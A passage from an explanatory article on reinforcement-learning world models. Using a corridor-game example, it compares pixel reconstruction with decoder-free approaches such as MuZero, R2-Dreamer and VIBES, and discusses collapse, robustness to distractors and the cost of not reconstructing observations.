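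Under this requirement, the model has to track the bar only where it affects whether the player can still win. A player at cell 0 after six actions has six left but needs seven to win, and a player there after ten actions has two left. Both have already lost, so every policy has a value of zero from either position, and the model can merge the two even though their pictures differ. It can't merge either with the opening position, from which the player can still win.

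This guarantee is hard to secure, though, because it can fail if even one deterministic policy is left out and that policy is the only optimal one. The corridor's 63 states and two keys allow about nine billion billion deterministic policies, and an agent in training gets evidence about only a few of them.

MuZero, which DeepMind used to master Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system of this type. It learns as follows:

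1. An encoder turns recent observations into a latent state.
2. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. Another network estimates the value of any latent state and suggests probabilities for the next action.
3. During play, MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions with these networks, chooses an action, and stores what happened along with the results of the search.
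4. During training, it starts from a stored position and passes the next few recorded actions through the dynamics network without any new observations.
5. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the recorded one, the value with an estimate based on the rewards that followed, and the suggested action probabilities with those that the search produced. Gradient descent adjusts all the networks together.

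No part of MuZero's loss compares a latent state with a picture. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, lowering this loss lowers an upper bound on the error in MuZero's values. They used this result to modify MuZero and got a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

The weakness is that rewards and values may contain very little information. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) tested MuDreamer on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game whose score gives extra credit for rare achievements. MuDreamer is a version of Dreamer, inspired by MuZero, that predicts values and the agent's actions instead of pixels. It scored 7.3%, against a published 14.5% for DreamerV3. MuDreamer had performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and the DeepMind Control tasks, where rewards are usually more frequent.

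### Predicting the next latent state

A model can get a denser signal by predicting its own next latent state. Researchers call this joint-embedding prediction, and Yann LeCun proposed it in 2022 as the basis of a general design for intelligent machines. An encoder f turns each observation into a latent state, a predictor g estimates the next one, and the loss is their distance:

L = ‖ g(f(oₜ), aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁) ‖².

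The encoder can leave out anything that is hard to predict, such as a flickering lamp, but it can also leave out everything else. If f returns the same list of numbers c for every picture and g always returns c, then L = ‖c − c‖² = 0. The loss is as low as it can be, yet the model can't tell any two pictures apart. Researchers call this failure collapse. In Dreamer, the reconstruction loss guards against it.

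Designers have found several other ways to prevent it:

- Contrastive methods make the model pick out the true next latent state from a set of wrong ones. A collapsed encoder can only guess, so with 16 candidates its loss is ln 16, or about 2.8, instead of zero. Hauri and Zenke note that these methods often need large batches of data and, citing LeCun, that they can struggle when latent states have many dimensions.
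- Some methods block the gradient through the target f(oₜ₊₁), so that training moves the prediction towards the target and not the reverse. The constant solution still exists, but training tends not to reach it.
- Redundancy reduction requires each number in the latent state to vary and to carry different information from the others.
- A designer can also use an encoder that somebody has already trained and keep it fixed. DINO-WM does this with general-purpose image features. The targets can't collapse because they never change, but the model can't recover anything that the encoder omits.

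TD-MPC2 combines this approach with MuZero's. It learns to predict the next latent state along with rewards and values, and blocks the gradient through the target latent state. To choose an action, it simulates a few steps in latent space and uses its value estimate to account for the rewards after that.

If the goal is an image rather than a reward, the planner can encode the image and search for actions whose predicted final latent state is close to that encoding. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, which starts from video models, plan this way. LeWorldModel's success with the cubes shows that planning with latent predictions can work. But DINO-WM's trouble with unfamiliar objects in the toy kitchen shows that distractors can still cause problems for a model that isn't trained to reconstruct them.

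Adding reconstruction to such a model can make it worse. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) describes DC-MPC, a planner that works without a decoder. When the researchers added a reconstruction term to its loss, it performed worse on a mix of easy and hard control tasks. They also suspect that DreamerV3 does badly at making a simulated dog run and a humanoid walk because its decoder reproduces the observations poorly.

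A difference between the experiments may explain why this seems to contradict Hafner and colleagues' finding that Dreamer depends mainly on its reconstruction gradients. Hafner and colleagues removed those gradients and put nothing in their place, whereas DC-MPC already had another detailed training signal when the researchers added reconstruction. Both results make sense if an agent needs some detailed training signal and pixels are one of several that work.

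### Dreamer with and without its decoder

Researchers can test that explanation more directly with Dreamer by replacing its decoder and keeping most of the rest. Hauri and Zenke trained it to predict features computed from the next frame instead. This version scored 16.2% on Crafter, but only 3.2% when they also removed the feature prediction. The agent evidently needed to learn detailed information about its observations, but could do so without reconstructing them.

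The 16.2% isn't clearly better than DreamerV3's 14.5%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10), and Hauri and Zenke took the DreamerV3 figure from an earlier publication instead of rerunning DreamerV3. Their agent seems to have found a slightly wider range of achievements, but it collected less total reward, 9.8 against 11.7.

The replacement also depended on the rest of the loss. Without the KL terms that make Dreamer's latent codes predictable, the score fell to 6.3%. Blocking the gradients from reward prediction lowered it less, to 12.7%.

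*R2-Dreamer*, by Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), uses redundancy reduction. It computes a list of features from each frame and a matching list from the latent state, then measures the correlation Cᵢⱼ between feature i of one list and feature j of the other over a batch of frames. The loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²,

with α = 0.0005. The first sum makes matching features agree, and the second discourages different features from repeating each other. Suppose there are two features. If the latent state is constant, it correlates with nothing, so all the Cs are 0 and the loss is 2. If the features agree but are copies of each other, all the Cs are 1 and the loss is only 0.001. Collapse is therefore far more costly than repetition.

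Morihira and colleagues found R2-Dreamer competitive with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on 20 DeepMind Control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, all with clean backgrounds. Removing the decoder cut the time for one training run from 7.0 hours to 4.4. They also shrank the important object in five tasks, in one case making a ball a twelfth of its usual size, and R2-Dreamer did much better on these than every other method they tried. One would expect a decoder to do the most harm on such tasks, because pixel loss gives tiny objects little weight.

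Many earlier models without decoders avoided collapse by training on randomly shifted copies of each image. In the tests with tiny objects, adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer made it significantly worse. Shifting an image by a few pixels can matter a great deal when an object is only a few pixels wide, though it makes little difference for a large robot.

Morihira and colleagues thought R2-Dreamer might also resist moving backgrounds, but left testing this for later work. Zhang and colleagues have since tested it in their study of STARWM, the system in which learned attention determines what the latent state must help to reconstruct. The table gives average returns over six control tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. For comparison, DreamerV3 averaged 826 on clean backgrounds.

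| Model | Video in order | Random video frames |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | 574 | 140 |
| STARWM, with attention also trained on reward | 538 | 542 |

Removing the decoder more than tripled the average return with ordered video but lowered it by over 40% with random frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to redundancy reduction, which works well when the background changes smoothly but has little useful signal when it changes completely at every step. The two columns aren't comparable, because the agents trained for three million steps with ordered video and one million with random frames. Each result comes from only three training runs. Even so, the gaps are large enough to show that removing the decoder doesn't by itself make an agent robust. The only model in the table that coped with both backgrounds still reconstructs images, but it uses reward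 to help decide which parts matter.

### Keeping only what affects reward

Bisimulation makes that use of reward exact. Two histories of observations and actions are bisimilar if every action gives them the same distribution of immediate rewards and the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar histories. An agent loses no expected reward by treating bisimilar histories as identical, because any sequence of actions would produce the same distribution of rewards from either one.

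The two lost positions in the corridor are bisimilar, since neither can lead to any reward. But bisimulation is stricter than matching values. If one door always gives a reward of ½ and another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, the doors have the same value but are not bisimilar.

Freed and colleagues built this idea into VIBES, a replacement for the part of Dreamer that trains the world model. Their argument against reconstruction concerns memory as well as wasted capacity. Dreamer assumes that the latent state contains everything from the past that could help to predict the next frame. A self-driving car trained this way would have a reason to remember the leaves on a tree, because doing so would help it draw the tree again. VIBES removes that incentive by maximising

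E Σₜ [ ln p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − ln p*(sₜ | full history) + ln p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ],

where s is the latent state. The last term trains the latent state to predict reward. The other two compare the world model's prediction of the next latent state with that of an adversary, a second network that receives every past observation and action. If the adversary predicts better, the latent state must be missing something it needs.

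Suppose the latent state in the corridor game records how many bar cells are lit but not how many actions the player has taken. The world model can then only give each bar cell a one-in-three chance of going out at the next action, while the adversary can count actions and so predicts the bar exactly. By the same arithmetic as for Dreamer's KL term, the world model scores worse by an average of 0.64 per action. Training can close this gap by adding the count to the latent state or by removing the bar. The reward term favours keeping both the count and the bar if running out of time reduces the agent's reward, but the model can drop both if the bar is only decoration.

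The objective doesn't penalise a latent state for keeping too much information, since a model that remembered its whole history would match the adversary perfectly. VIBES instead adds a small amount of fixed noise to the latent state to limit how much information it can hold. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't prove this will remove distractors, so the evidence for this is experimental.

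They tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, using background videos that were absent from training. They also tested the same architecture with a reconstruction loss and with the adversary removed. The table shows average returns over five runs after 500,000 steps:

| Method | All six tasks | Reacher | Cheetah run | Walker walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 309 | 547 |
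| VIBES architecture with reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 469 | 639 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 436 | 556 |
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 489 | 574 |

The last three rows are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Dropping reconstruction accounts for 189 of the 284 points between the second row and the last, and the adversary accounts for the other 95. The benefit is very large on Reacher, where the arm's actions never move the target, but reconstruction was almost as good at making the cheetah run and had the highest average for walking.

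With still backgrounds, the advantage disappeared. In two robot-arm tasks set against photographs of real rooms, VIBES averaged 562 for lifting a cube and 757 for turning a tap, while a DreamerV3 model with about three times as many parameters averaged 607 and 851. DreamerV3 scored higher on both tasks, but Freed and colleagues found neither difference significant. With six runs per method, this doesn't establish that the two perform equally well.

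The models had nevertheless learned very different things. The researchers took each frame's latent state and found the five most similar ones from other episodes. With DreamerV3, about 41% of these came from the same room as the original frame, compared with 8% for VIBES in the cube task and 6% in the tap task. Random matching would give about 1%. So DreamerV3 was storing a lot about the rooms, but its network was apparently large enough to do this and still perform the task.

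VIBES also learned to control a simulated snake with 100 links faster than both reconstruction-based models did. Each observation in this task was a list of 401 measurements, so reconstruction can slow learning even when the observations are not images.

### What an agent gives up

A model that learns only what affects reward has nothing to learn until the agent finds a reward, so its latent states can collapse when rewards are rare. The adversary in VIBES doesn't prevent this. If every recorded reward is zero, there is nothing to predict, so the adversary gains no advantage over a constant latent state and a collapsed model gets the best possible score. MuZero would have the same problem in a corridor where the player has never reached the goal. The objection doesn't apply to Dreamer-CDP and R2-Dreamer, which also lack a decoder but learn from every frame, whether or not it brings a reward.

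Information that is useless for one task may also be essential for the next. A model trained on the original corridor can give the same latent state to a player at cell 0 after six actions and a player there after ten, because neither can reach cell 7. If the goal moves to cell 4, the first player can still win and the second can't, but the latent state doesn't distinguish them. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES has to relearn its latent states when the reward changes. Large models such as Dreamer 4 instead learn from video without being given the task, which takes far more data and computation.

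The best evidence that reconstruction helps prepare agents for unknown tasks comes from *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026). The agents explored without task rewards, each driven by one of 24 artificial motives, such as seeking situations that the model predicts badly. Each agent used DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer or NE-Dreamer, which predicts features of the next frame. The researchers then measured how well an agent could do a task using what its world model had already learned.

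Reconstruction did best overall when the agents worked from images. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best agent, before practising the task, reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on it from the start. After 500,000 steps of practice, the best combination, which again used DreamerV3, scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

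When agents received joint positions instead of images, however, R2-Dreamer gave the best results in moving from standing to running. In Craftax, motives that reward an agent for controlling its surroundings also worked better without reconstruction. Keller and colleagues caution that the three models differ in more than their losses, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder. Still, it supports the main argument for reconstruction, that it is reasonable to learn about pixels when nobody knows which details will matter. Balestriero and LeCun argued against this in the context of image recognition, because pixel loss gives some details more weight than others and these may be the wrong ones.

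A model that reconstructs nothing is still harder to check. When a model predicts a picture, a person or a program can find the cells it got wrong. A predicted latent state is a list of numbers defined by the model's own encoder, and it can only be compared with another list from the same encoder. If the encoder ignores the corridor's bar, the predicted and actual latent states will agree at every step while the bar runs down.

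A designer can train a separate decoder to draw what the latent state contains, without letting it affect the rest of the model. Hauri and Zenke did this to see what their agent had learned. Such a decoder would draw the missing bar as a blur, and comparing that drawing with the record would reveal the error. But the model still wouldn't learn to keep track of the bar, because the decoder's errors aren't used to train the encoder. The designer would have to change the training objective to fix this. An agent playing alone would learn about the time limit only when its attempt ended.
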